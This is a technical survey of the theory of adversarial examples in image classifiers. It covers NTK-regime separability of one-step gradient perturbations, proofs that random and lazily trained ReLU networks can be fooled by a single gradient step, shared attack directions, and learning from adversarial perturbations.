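This is too little to fit the data. Before training, f(x) has a standard deviation of 0.71, so an input has about a 16 per cent chance of starting more than 0.71 on the wrong side of zero. Weights within the stated radius cannot classify such an input correctly. An input that starts on the boundary ends with yf(x) at most 0.71 and a logistic loss of at least 0.40. If the network misclassifies half its inputs at the start, the average loss cannot fall below 0.20, but the adapted lemma states that it is at most ε for an arbitrary ε.

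The original theorem does not have this problem, because its radius includes the factor n³ · log m/δ. Let R be the factor needed to reach a given accuracy when both layers may move by R/√m. Higher accuracy requires a larger R. An average logistic loss of 0.01 requires an average yf(x) of at least 4.6, so R must be at least 4.6/0.71, or about 6.5, even for a single input that starts on the boundary.

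With this factor, the correction for the readout weights becomes 2R/√d instead of 2/√d. The width cancels out, so making the network wider does not help. The proof works only if d is well above R².

Training only the hidden weights, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues do, leads to a similar condition. Because the inputs have length √d, changing an output by 4.6 through the hidden weights alone requires a ΔW with spectral norm of at least about 4.6/√d, which is far more than 1/√m in a network much wider than d. The correction for the hidden weights is then also of order R/√d. The two papers scale their weights differently, and a movement of R/√m in the original scaling becomes about R/√(2d) in the scaling used here.

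### How far random labels push the weights

R also depends on the data, and we can roughly estimate this dependence for random labels. In the two-layer model, with one learning rate for all weights, training fits the labels almost entirely by changing the readout weights, because the squared norm of the output's gradient is about m/2 for the readout weights and about d/2 for the hidden weights, and m is much larger than d. Allen-Zhu and colleagues warn that, with some choices of scale, training all layers together can amount to training the last layer alone, so they train only the hidden layers.

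Suppose the labels are random. The readout change raises the sum of yᵢf(xᵢ) over the data by

⟨Δa, Σ yᵢσ(Wxᵢ)⟩ ≤ ‖Δa‖ · ‖Σ yᵢσ(Wxᵢ)‖.

The n vectors σ(Wxᵢ) have length √(m/2) and random signs, so, as in a random walk, their sum has length about √(nm/2). With ‖Δa‖ at most R/√m, the average of yᵢf(xᵢ) rises by at most R/√(2n). Raising it to 4.6 requires R to be at least about 6.5√n.

In a wide network, the correction for the readout weights is at most about R/√(2d), a tighter bound than the published 2R/√d. This correction has to stay below 0.4, so at CIFAR-10's dimension the proof works only for R up to about 31. Combining the two conditions gives n ≤ 23, so the repaired proof covers about 23 randomly labelled images, whereas up to 3,072 linearly independent perturbations are separable in any case. Even with a less exact fit, where the average yf(x) only has to reach 1, the limit is about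 490 images, still less than a sixth of d.

True labels are easier to fit than random ones. If images of one class tend to activate the same hidden units, the sum of the vectors yᵢσ(Wxᵢ) is longer than a random walk would give, so a smaller change in the weights is enough to fit the labels. How much smaller depends on the data set and has to be measured.

### A nearby network that loses separability

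These calculations limit where the proof applies, but its conclusion may hold more widely. The bound R/√(2d) assumes that the readout weights move in the worst possible direction, and gradient descent may well move them in a less harmful one. However, no proof that uses only the distance moved can extend far beyond R = √d, because the perturbations are not separable for some weights at that distance.

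To find them, write the ReLU as σ(z) = ½z + ½|z|. The untrained network then splits into a linear half and an even half:

f(x) = ½⟨Wᵀa, x⟩ + ½aᵀ|Wx|.

The linear half has the gradient ½Wᵀa at every input, which is why all the input gradients point partly along Wᵀa. In a network much wider than d, changing the readout weights by Δa = −(d/m)WWᵀa subtracts almost exactly ½⟨Wᵀa, x⟩ from the output, cancelling the linear half. This change has length about √(d/m), so R is √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10.

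The remaining network satisfies f(−x) = f(x). Its gradients at x and −x are exactly opposite, so no vector can separate a data set that contains both. For two perpendicular inputs, its gradients are also nearly perpendicular, whereas the original network's were 60 degrees apart. Such gradients behave much more like unrelated directions, which stop being separable at around 2d points.

Training probably moves the weights some way towards this network. The linear half of an untrained network is unrelated to the labels, and fitting the labels means correcting the outputs that it gets wrong. But training also adds gradients that depend on the data, and these might supply a different separating vector. Deciding between these possibilities requires an experiment or an analysis of the path that gradient descent follows.

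### Experiments with a small learning rate

Zhang and colleagues ran such experiments in 2022 and 2023. They used a small constant learning rate to "mimic", as the preprint puts it, a model that stays close to initialisation, rather than training a network directly in the NTK regime.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, with batches of 128 images and the usual random cropping and flipping. Every 10 epochs, they saved the network and used it to generate one-step perturbations. They flattened each perturbation into a vector, gave it the label of its image, and fitted a linear classifier to the vectors with 50 steps of L-BFGS.

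The network's accuracy on the training images rose steadily to 100 per cent. The linear classifiers fitted the perturbations perfectly at every snapshot, although a linear classifier could not fit the images themselves well. The perturbation classifiers also did well on perturbations of test images.

Perfect accuracy on the perturbations is strong evidence, because the linear classifier has far too little capacity to fit 50,000 arbitrary labels. If the vectors and labels were random, a least-squares classifier in 3,072 dimensions would get about 27 per cent of ten-class labels right, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. Finding a perfect classifier proves that the perturbations are separable, but a fit that falls short of 100 per cent after 50 steps does not prove that they are inseparable. Perturbations differ greatly in length once the network is confident about some images and not others.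 These differences do not affect separability through the origin, but they can slow the fitting.

Several variations gave similar results:

- **Width.** Two-layer convolutional networks with widths of 4, 16, 64, 128 and 256, trained at a rate of 0.01 for 50 epochs, had almost perfectly separable perturbations throughout. These networks reached only about 80 per cent accuracy on the images.
- **Architecture.** The perturbations of VGG11, an older convolutional network, and WRN28-4, a wider relative of ResNet-18, behaved similarly at a learning rate of 0.001 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
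- **Norm.** So did those of ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
- **Targeted attacks.** Here the attacker steps towards a chosen wrong class, and the linear classifier has to recover that class from the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first variation that the width requirement can be very weak in practice. Describing the width as 4 is somewhat misleading, because a convolutional network applies each filter at many positions. If the filters cover every position of a 32-by-32 image, a width of 4 means 4,096 hidden units, which is more than the number of input dimensions. Theorem 3.6 also doesn't cover these networks, because it assumes that training has brought the loss close to zero, and their accuracy is 80 per cent.

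In the targeted attacks, the target was always the next class in the list, so every image of class 3 had target 4. Sorting perturbations by target is therefore the same task as sorting them by true class, with the classes renamed. Random targets would have made a better test, because the image would carry no information about the label the classifier has to recover.

### Ten classes and signed steps

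The experiments also go beyond the theorem in two ways that have little to do with training. A short calculation covers both for an untrained network.

With ten classes, the network has ten readout vectors a₁, …, a₁₀. The last-layer error for class k is the predicted probability of k, minus 1 if k is the true class. The perturbation is the sum of the ten input gradients, each multiplied by the error for its class. The vector Wᵀaₖ has an inner product of about ½ with the gradient for class k and close to 0 with the others, so its inner product with the perturbation is about half the error for class k. Only the true class has a negative error, so a linear classifier with weight vectors −Wᵀaₖ identifies the true class. For a targeted attack, the same calculation recovers the target, even if the attacker chose it at random.

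The signed step is the other difference. Zhang and colleagues put their ℓ2 runs in an appendix, so the main runs presumably used an ℓ∞ budget and hence the signed step. Their proof does not cover it, but at random initialisation the split Wᵀa = ∇f(x) + b(x) does:

⟨Wᵀa, sign(∇f(x))⟩ = ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + ⟨b(x), sign(∇f(x))⟩.

The first term on the right is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, about 31 at CIFAR-10's dimension. For fixed readout sizes and a fixed set of active units, b(x) is still Gaussian and independent of the gradient, so the second term is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The sum is positive by more than 40 standard deviations, so for an untrained two-layer network −Wᵀa also separates the signed perturbations, by a wider margin than the plain ones.

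### Were the networks lazy?

A small learning rate is a weak proxy for the NTK regime. When steps are very small, gradient descent follows a fixed path through weight space, and reducing the rate further only slows movement along it. The rate does not change the network's width or scale, which determine how lazy the training is. It does limit how far the weights can move in 100 epochs (about 39,000 steps at this batch size), but the ResNet-18 reached 100 per cent training accuracy, so its outputs must have changed considerably.

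Zhang and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved, how many units switched or how much the NTK changed. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) measured the change in the NTK by comparing it before and after training with a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. They used one minus this score as the strength of feature learning. They also trained each network a second time on shuffled labels. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the strength of feature learning did not distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled ones.

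In a fully connected network trained on synthetic functions, Göring and colleagues found a difference between true and shuffled labels once there were about 3,000 training examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference but barely changed the test error. How lazy a network looks can therefore depend on its output scale, even when that scale has little effect on performance. They also found that a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 performs about as well as its own NTK with up to roughly 10,000 training images, and better than it with more. Zhang and colleagues used different networks, but the result is a reason to doubt that an ordinary ResNet trained on all 50,000 images behaves like its linearisation.

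"Close to initialisation" can describe single units or their combined effect, and even in very wide networks, tiny changes in single units can add up. St-Arnaud and colleagues showed this experimentally and also proved that the activations of the last hidden layer do not stay constant in infinitely wide networks. The corrections in Theorem 3.6 behave similarly. Each readout weight moves by only about R/m, which vanishes as width grows, but the correction depends on the combined movement of all the weights and stays at order R/√d. Increasing the width therefore makes training lazier but does not strengthen this part of the proof.

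A network can also approach its linearisation slowly as its width m grows. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the gap between a network's output and its linear expansion in the weights. At the distance from initialisation that training needs, their bound shrinks only as m^(−1/6), ignoring logarithmic factors, so making it ten times smaller requires a network a million times wider. The true gap may well shrink faster.

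Zhang and colleagues do not report training on shuffled labels, which would have been the hardest test of the theorem because random labels require the largest movement from initialisation. By the estimate above, R is at least 1,450 for 50,000 images with two random classes, while the proof requires R to be at most 31. If perturbations stayed separable in such a network, the explanation would have to be the path that training took, because the weights would not have stayed close to initialisation.

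They also fitted a new linear classifier at every snapshot. This tests whether any separating hyperplane exists, but Theorem 3.6 gives a specific one that should still work after training. In a two-layer network, one can check this by saving Wᵀa before training and computing its inner products with the input gradients afterwards. If the smallest inner product stays near 0.4, the initial weights still account for the separability. If it falls to zero while the fitted classifiers remain perfect, training has replaced the original separating vector with a different one.

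## Why does one gradient step fool these networks, and does one direction work for every input?

A one-step perturbation raises the loss to first order, but the prediction changes only if the output f(x) changes sign. Bubeck and colleagues proved that in a random two-layer network, a single short step along the input gradient almost always changes the sign. Their network has the same form and scale as the one in Zhang and colleagues' theorems, except that each readout weight is +1/√m or −1/√m.

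### Why a short step is enough

The input has length √d, while the output and the input gradient are both of order 1. If f were exactly linear around x, it would reach zero at a distance of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ from x. That distance is also of order 1, which is much smaller than √d.

A random linear function ⟨w, x⟩ behaves the same way. In high dimension w is nearly perpendicular to x, so the output has size about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d, and an attacker can flip its sign by moving x a distance of about ‖x‖/√d along w or −w. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the linear case to show that this distance is essentially the smallest possible, because a random linear classifier very probably keeps its prediction under much smaller changes.

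A ReLU network is not linear, so Bubeck and colleagues need a lemma that measures the error. Write g for ∇f(x), and take a step of (η/‖g‖²)g, which would change a linear function by exactly η. Then

|f(x + (η/‖g‖²)g) − (f(x) + η)| ≤ |η|·ρ,

where ρ is the largest change in the gradient, relative to its length, within a distance |η|/‖g‖ of x. With η = −2f(x), the step aims for −f(x), and the sign flips whenever ρ is below one half.

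The rest of the proof shows that ρ is small. For a smooth activation function, the matrix of second derivatives controls how fast the gradient changes. Its m terms have random signs and largely cancel, so it multiplies the length of any vector by at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore hardly changes over distances much smaller than √d.

With a ReLU, the gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. At d = 3,072, a step of length 1 in a fixed direction rotates the input by about one degree, which rotates the gradient by about six degrees and changes it by about 11 per cent of its length. But the lemma requires a bound that holds for every direction at once, including directions that depend on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore cover the ball around x with a fine grid and bound the change at each grid point. Moving from a grid point to any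 point near it switches fewer than 4d units. Together these change the gradient by at most about √(d/m), ignoring logarithms, so the network must be wider than d.

The ReLU theorem requires the width m to be at least of order d·log² d and at most about exp(d^0.24). According to a remark in the paper, any exponent below one half would also work. For smooth activations, the width has no such lower limit and only has to stay below exponential in d. For the step to succeed with probability 1 − γ, its length has to grow like √log(1/γ).

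These conditions describe very high dimensions. If the unspecified constants were 1, the ReLU theorem would require a width of about 198,000 at d = 3,072. It would also require log⁴ m to be smaller than d/log d, but at that width log⁴ m is about 22,000 and d/log d is about 380. In experiments, the attack works at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew 10,000 samples at each size and found that every prediction could be flipped once d and m exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly at somewhat larger sizes.

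They left the case of exponentially wide networks open, but expected these networks to behave more like infinitely wide ones. An infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal.

### From narrow networks to any width

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these results in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before it. They showed that gradient descent with many small steps flips the prediction within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

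Daniely and Schacham's argument relies on a weaker property than local linearity. A random matrix that maps into a much smaller space still reaches every direction in that space after most of its columns are deleted. Switching neurons off deletes columns, so the input gradient cannot become short anywhere near x. The gradient may change direction, but an attacker who keeps following it changes the output at a steady rate. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The inputs had norm 28, and for most of 1,000 examples gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away.

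Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. Layers may widen or narrow, provided the smallest width exceeds a power of the logarithm of the largest. That power grows with depth, and the constant in the step length grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is necessary because, when depth grows polynomially with d, there is a constant probability that a random ReLU network's output barely changes with its input, so that no nearby input gives an output of the opposite sign.

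In 2022, Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and settled the exponential case by showing that very wide random networks are just as vulnerable. Their theorem only requires m to tend to infinity with d, so it also covers widths close to d, which lie between the ranges of the two earlier two-layer results. The activation function must be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows at most polynomially.

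They gain this generality by proving linearity only along the gradient. For a step of s·∇f(x) against the sign of the output, they show that the output changes by s times the average squared slope of the activation function (one half for ReLU), plus a vanishing error. A second theorem gives an explicit failure probability for activations with bounded slope, but it includes a term of order d^(−1/4). At d = 3,072, that term alone contributes about 0.27 if the unspecified constant is 1.

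More recently, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* then showed that a single gradient step finds one at distance ‖x‖/√d when the depth is constant and the width does not increase too much from layer to layer.

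### Lazily trained networks

All these theorems concern untrained networks. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the two-layer result to trained networks. They fix the readout weights, train only the hidden weights, and call the training lazy if no hidden unit's weight vector moves by more than C₀/√m. Their initial hidden weights have variance 1 and their inputs have length 1, so a step of relative size 1/√d has length 1/√d.

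For a fixed input, their Theorem 3.1 holds with high probability for all weights inside this ball simultaneously. For each choice of weights, a single gradient step of length O(1/√d) flips the prediction. The width must be between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24).

The proof checks that training cannot remove any of the three ingredients of the attack:

1. The output stays of order 1. Moving every unit by C₀/√m changes f(x) by at most C₀.
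2. The gradient stays long, at √d/4 or more. Only about √m of the m units lie close enough to zero to switch.
3. The gradient changes by much less than √d over the length of the step.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on robust error, the probability that a random input is misclassified or has a misclassified point within the attacker's budget. If a step flips the prediction, either the original prediction or the new one is wrong, whatever the label. The theorem's guarantee fails at any given input with probability at most γ, so it fails on more than a tenth of inputs with probability at most 10γ. With a budget of about 1/√d, the robust error is therefore at least 0.9 with probability at least 1 − 10γ. This bound holds however the network reached its weights, so adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) cannot help as long as the weights stay in the ball.

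For CIFAR-10 images, the permitted range of widths is probably empty. With d = 3,072, the lower limit of d^2.4 is about 230 million, while the upper limit of exp(d^0.24) is about 960. If the constant in the upper limit is 1, some widths satisfy both limits only above about three million input dimensions, the size of a colour photograph with a million pixels.

Separability also holds within the same ball when d is large. By estimates like those for Theorem 3.6 of Zhang and colleagues, movement within this ball changes the inner product of Wᵀa with an input gradient by at most about C₀/√d. For C₀ = 10 and d = 3,072, that is 0.18, compared with a starting value of about one half. Unlike the radius in that theorem, this radius is large enough to allow the network to fit the data, because the outputs can move by up to C₀.

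### How robustness changed with distance from initialisation

Wang and colleagues tested their theorem on the zeros and ones from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They resized the images to between 25 and 784 pixels and trained networks 1,000 to 100,000 units wide, stopping if any unit left the ball. Every network had a test error below 1 per cent. The smallest successful one-step perturbation, relative to the input, shrank roughly as 1/√d. The theorem requires a width of about nine million at 784 pixels, so the pattern also holds in networks much narrower than the theorem covers.

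Larger values of C₀, from 10 to 40, made the networks harder to fool with one step. The gradients also became longer, which alone would make an attack easier. Since the required distance is roughly |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, the outputs must have grown faster than the gradients.

In a second experiment, they trained adversarially with PGD and pulled the weights back into the ball after every step. With 1,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy against PGD fell sharply once the perturbation was longer than about 5/√d. They then varied the width and the radius, keeping the perturbation length at 0.2 and the input at 784 pixels. Networks whose weights could move further than about 25/√m became completely robust to the attack, but robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero at smaller radii.

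Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. More cautiously, it may require only a large C₀. If the threshold stays near 25/√m in wider networks, each unit's movement shrinks toward zero as m grows, which is still lazy training in the usual sense. A perturbation of length 0.2 is 5.6/√d at this input size, and a larger C₀ allows outputs large enough that this perturbation does not flip their sign. The theorem fixes C₀ as d grows, so it does not rule out robustness at a given d with a larger C₀.

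### The dispute with Gao and colleagues

This distinction bears on an apparent contradiction with *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019). They used the NTK to prove that adversarial training brings the loss under the training attack within ε of the best achievable robust loss. They also state that this best loss is close to zero, and that adversarial training therefore finds a robust classifier.

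Wang and colleagues object that Gao and colleagues make a crucial assumption, that a robust network exists in the NTK regime. They suggest that their theorem may show this assumption to be false. If so, even the best robust loss would be high, and coming close to it would not make a network robust. They also point out that the earlier result bounds only the error on training data.

The last point is correct, but the theorem does not refute the assumption in general. For a fixed data set, a radius of R/√m with a large R is still in the NTK regime when m is large enough, and R may be too large for a short step to succeed. The theorem also applies only up to a certain width, whereas NTK arguments usually fix the data and let the width grow.

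A third difference between the two papers, whether the last-layer weights are tied, may matter more than Wang and colleagues allow. They call such differences "potentially unimportant". A common way to tie the weights is to create hidden units in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite readout weights. The untrained network then outputs zero everywhere and has no input gradient, so it lacks the large random gradient that the vulnerability proof relies on. In a wide network, small changes to the weights do not restore that gradient. The shared direction Wᵀa also vanishes, because each pair contributes zero to it.

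Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, also trace the problem to initialisation. For networks learning quadratic functions from unlimited data, they found that linearised lazy training can worsen robustness because the random initial weights are badly scaled. On this view, the random function the network computes before training remains afterwards and adds a gradient unrelated to the task.

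Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Li and Telgarsky (2023) later went beyond training error in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*. They proved that adversarial training of shallow networks near initialisation, with early stopping and an idealised attacker, can reach the best possible adversarial test error on general data distributions. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem only if "near initialisation" allows a larger distance or a different starting point than that theorem does.

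*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually reduces robustness in the NTK regime. The 2026 paper describes the robustness of NTK networks after standard training as largely unexplored.

### One direction for every input

For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues remark that their proof would also work with a step along Σaᵢwᵢ, which is the shared direction Wᵀa.

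This attack and the separability theorem both rely on the inner product T(x), the rate at which the output rises as the input moves along Wᵀa. Separability only requires T(x) to be positive at every data point. If T(x) also stays close to one half throughout the attack's step along Wᵀa, the step changes the sign of any typical output.

For any differentiable f with two labels, separability means that a single direction raises the output at every data point. Whether a step in that direction changes any predictions depends on how large the outputs are.

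The sizes for d = 3,072 follow from the earlier estimates. The third column gives the step needed to bring an output of 0.71 (one standard deviation) to zero.

| Direction of the step | Change in output per unit length | Length needed | Share of input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input's own gradient | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Signs of that gradient (FGSM) | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.3% |
| The shared direction Wᵀa | 0.50 | 1.4 | 2.6% |
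| A random direction | 0.013 | about 55 | about 100% |

An attacker who uses one direction for every input therefore has to move each input only about 40 per cent farther than one who computes a separate gradient each time. The last row is an extrapolation, since the network is no longer linear over such a distance, but it shows that random noise has little effect compared with an attack. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied this average sensitivity to random perturbations, and its bounds for lazy training depend strongly on the initialisation. Greater depth improves robustness under one standard scaling of the initial weights and reduces it under two others. We can infer little about the first three rows from such results.

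The attacker still needs to know the sign of the network's current prediction for the input. Adding a positive multiple of Wᵀa raises every output, so it can only turn negative predictions positive. A vector of length 1.4 in this direction flips about 68 per cent of the negative predictions, and one of length 2.8, or 5 per cent of the input's length, flips about 95 per cent. The opposite vectors do the same for positive predictions.

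A universal perturbation in the strict sense is one fixed vector that fools the network on many inputs. If a random network splits a data set evenly between its two classes, adding a multiple of Wᵀa can flip the labels of at most about half the inputs. But a particular network may give most photographs the same label, because raw images are at most 90 degrees apart and the outputs of a wide random ReLU network at two such inputs have a correlation of at least 0.32. One vector could then flip the labels of most photographs.

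The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2017 also transferred between different trained networks. A direction shared across one network's inputs does not explain this transfer, because two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular vectors Wᵀa, and a step along one barely changes the other network's output. If trained networks share a vulnerable direction, it must come from their data or their architecture.

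### Fooling the network and being separable

Although the same vector appears in both results, neither property implies the other. The step size η affects whether the perturbations fool the network, but not whether they are separable. With η = 1, the perturbations of Zhang and colleagues move a correctly classified output towards zero by half the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. In a random network, this flips only about a quarter of the correctly classified inputs, while η = 10 flips about 90 per cent. The perturbations are equally separable in both cases, and would remain separable even with a tiny η that fooled the network on almost no inputs.

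Perturbations can also fool a network without being separable. Replacing the ReLU with ½|z| gives the even half of the network analysed in the previous section. The typical output and the gradient length both fall to one half, so the distance to zero is still about 1. The theorem of Montanari and Wu covers this activation function, so one gradient step flips the prediction at any fixed input with high probability. But this network's perturbations are inseparable on any data set that contains both x and −x.

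Whether one gradient step fools a network and whether one direction works for every input depend on different averages over a standard normal input z. Fooling a network along its own gradient requires the activation function's average squared slope to be positive, which holds for every non-constant activation in the theorem. The gradient's inner product with the shared direction Wᵀa is close to the average slope. This average is one half for the ReLU and zero for ½|z|, whose positive and negative slopes cancel. A network with activation ½|z| therefore lacks this shared direction but is just as vulnerable to a step along its own gradient.

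### Fully trained networks

Outside the lazy regime, the size of the output and the length of the gradient can't be derived from the random initial weights, and the network may not be locally linear. Bubeck and colleagues recall that training on one-step adversarial examples makes networks somewhat resistant to one-step attacks, but multi-step attacks still fool them.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric account of vulnerability in fully trained networks. They consider the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network reaches that confidence. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples vary in, using a measure based on how evenly the variance is spread. For a CIFAR-10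 network with 94.78 per cent ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class.

They argue that a class region extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image, including images of other classes. They call the mismatch between the dimension of these regions and that of natural images "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust network's class regions had dimensions far from that of natural images.

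The correlation supports a connection, but dimension alone cannot explain the vulnerability. A linear classifier divides the space into two full-dimensional halves whether the data lie near the boundary or far from it. The sampling method may also account for part of the result. If a small change makes the network confident about almost any noise image, the samples remain nearly as spread out as the noise they started from. The high dimension would then be another sign of the vulnerability rather than its cause.

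Their simplified model also predicts larger distances than real attacks use. It treats a class region as a random ellipsoid, and if the ellipsoid is full-dimensional, a random image lies at a distance of about 7 from it. The standard budget of 8/255 per colour value allows a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7. In random networks, the boundary is closer than the model predicts because the gradient is large relative to the output. In trained networks, the data also shape this gradient.

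## What do the perturbations reveal about the training data?

Before training, the separating vector −Wᵀa contains no information about the data, because W and a are drawn at random, independently of the images. A classifier trained on an untrained network's perturbations should therefore be useless on ordinary images. After training, however, the perturbations contain enough information about the classes to train a second classifier that works on ordinary images.

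### Training on mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) discovered this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, then chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image so that the network would assign it to that class. The attack used 100 steps of PGD, rather than one, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They labelled each perturbed image with its target class, trained a new network from scratch on these images, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

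Nearly every label in this training set would look wrong to a person. For example, a picture of a dog may be labelled "ship". If the targets are random, an image's visible content is unrelated to its label, so the new network can learn only from the perturbations. It classified 63.3 per cent of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent by guessing.

In a harder version of the experiment, the target was always the next class in the list, so an image's visible content predicted its incorrect training label. A network that relied on that content would assign every test image to the next class and score about zero, but the new network scored 43.7 per cent.

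In a control experiment where an adversarially trained network supplied the next-class perturbations, the new network learned from the visible content of the images. Its accuracy on clean images fell to 5.8 per cent, and it assigned 65.5 per cent of them to the next class.

This procedure is called perturbation learning. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki repeated it on more data sets, using a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. They chose each target at random from the classes other than the true one, so every label was wrong.

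| Experiment | Data set | Random targets | Next-class targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues | MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% |
| Kumano and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% |

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to non-robust features. They define a feature as any quantity computed from the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. They argue that ordinary training makes a network use every useful feature it can find, and that an attack works by changing the non-robust ones. They do not claim that this explains all adversarial examples, and they cite Nakkiran's construction of perturbations that fool one network,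 do not transfer to others, and cannot be used to train a good classifier.

### Why the wrong labels do not matter

With two classes and a single gradient step, the role of the target label is easy to work out. An attacker with target t, either +1 or −1, adds

r = εt · ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖,

which raises the output if t = +1 and lowers it if t = −1. The second classifier receives r with the label t. Since t² = 1, the product tr is ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ whichever target the attacker chose. The label cancels here just as it did in the condition for separability, so both questions are about the same vectors, the input gradients of the first network. The only difference is a sign. A targeted perturbation lowers the loss for its label, so Wᵀa separates targeted perturbations where −Wᵀa separated the untargeted ones.

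The simplest second classifier is linear and uses the average of the vectors tr as its weight vector. If the first network is untrained and the inputs point in varied directions, this average is close to Wᵀa. On a clean image x, the classifier computes ⟨Wᵀa, x⟩. The sign of this value agrees with the untrained network's prediction about 75 per cent of the time, but it is unrelated to the true class. Perturbation learning therefore does no better than chance even though the perturbations are perfectly separable, so separability alone is not evidence that perturbations contain class information.

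### The random part and the data part

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how training changes the gradients of a wide network in the lazy regime. Their network is the one from the separability theorems with a bias added to each hidden unit:

f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx + c).

The biases c start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and W and a start as before. Training runs gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for a time T. It changes W and c but not the readout weights a. The theorems allow any differentiable loss that never rises as yf(x) increases. The simplest is the identity loss, −yf(x), whose derivative with respect to yf(x) is always −1, so the loss weights every example equally throughout training.

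Let wᵢ be the weights of hidden unit i. If no unit switches on or off during training, the identity loss moves them to

wᵢ(T) = wᵢ(0) + aᵢ · (T/n) · Σ yₖxₖ, summed over the inputs xₖ on which unit i is active.

The input gradient at x is the sum of aᵢwᵢ(T) over the units active on x. Substituting the formula for wᵢ(T) gives

∇f(x) ≈ ∇f₀(x) + (T/n) Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ.

The first term, the random part, is the gradient of the untrained network. The second, the data part, is a weighted sum of the labelled training inputs. The weight Φ(x, xₖ) is the probability that a random hidden unit is active on both x and xₖ, so training inputs more similar to x get larger weights.

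Theorem 3.3 of Kumano and colleagues states that, with high probability, a one-step perturbation is parallel to the data part plus a remainder, which includes the random part and has length of order 1, up to logarithmic factors. The data part can grow as T√d, but only if the labelled inputs yₖxₖ point in similar directions. For other losses, a separate weight for each example replaces T, equal to the total force that the example exerted during training.

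The data can be arbitrary, but the network must be wide. If the second network trains for time T′, the width m must exceed d²(T + T′)², again up to constant and logarithmic factors. With d = 3,072 and T = T′ = 3, that is about 340 million hidden units.

### A term missing from the theorem

The bound on the remainder needs a correction when the inputs are correlated. Training can move the input to a hidden unit by an amount of order dT/√m. To limit how many units switch, the proof takes the √m units whose inputs start closest to zero and treats the largest of these inputs as order 1, when it is of order 1/√m. For example, among 10,000 standard normal numbers, the 100 closest to zero lie within about 0.013 of it. The number of units that switch can therefore be of order dT√m rather than √m.

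The contributions of these units do not cancel either, because the sign of a unit's readout weight determines whether training pushes it on or off. Their combined effect remains even at infinite width. The trained part of the output is then

(T/n) Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ)(⟨x, xₖ⟩ + 1),

and differentiating this product with respect to x gives two terms for each training input. One is Φ(x, xₖ)xₖ, as in the theorem. The other is (⟨x, xₖ⟩ + 1) times the gradient of Φ, and it comes from the switching units.

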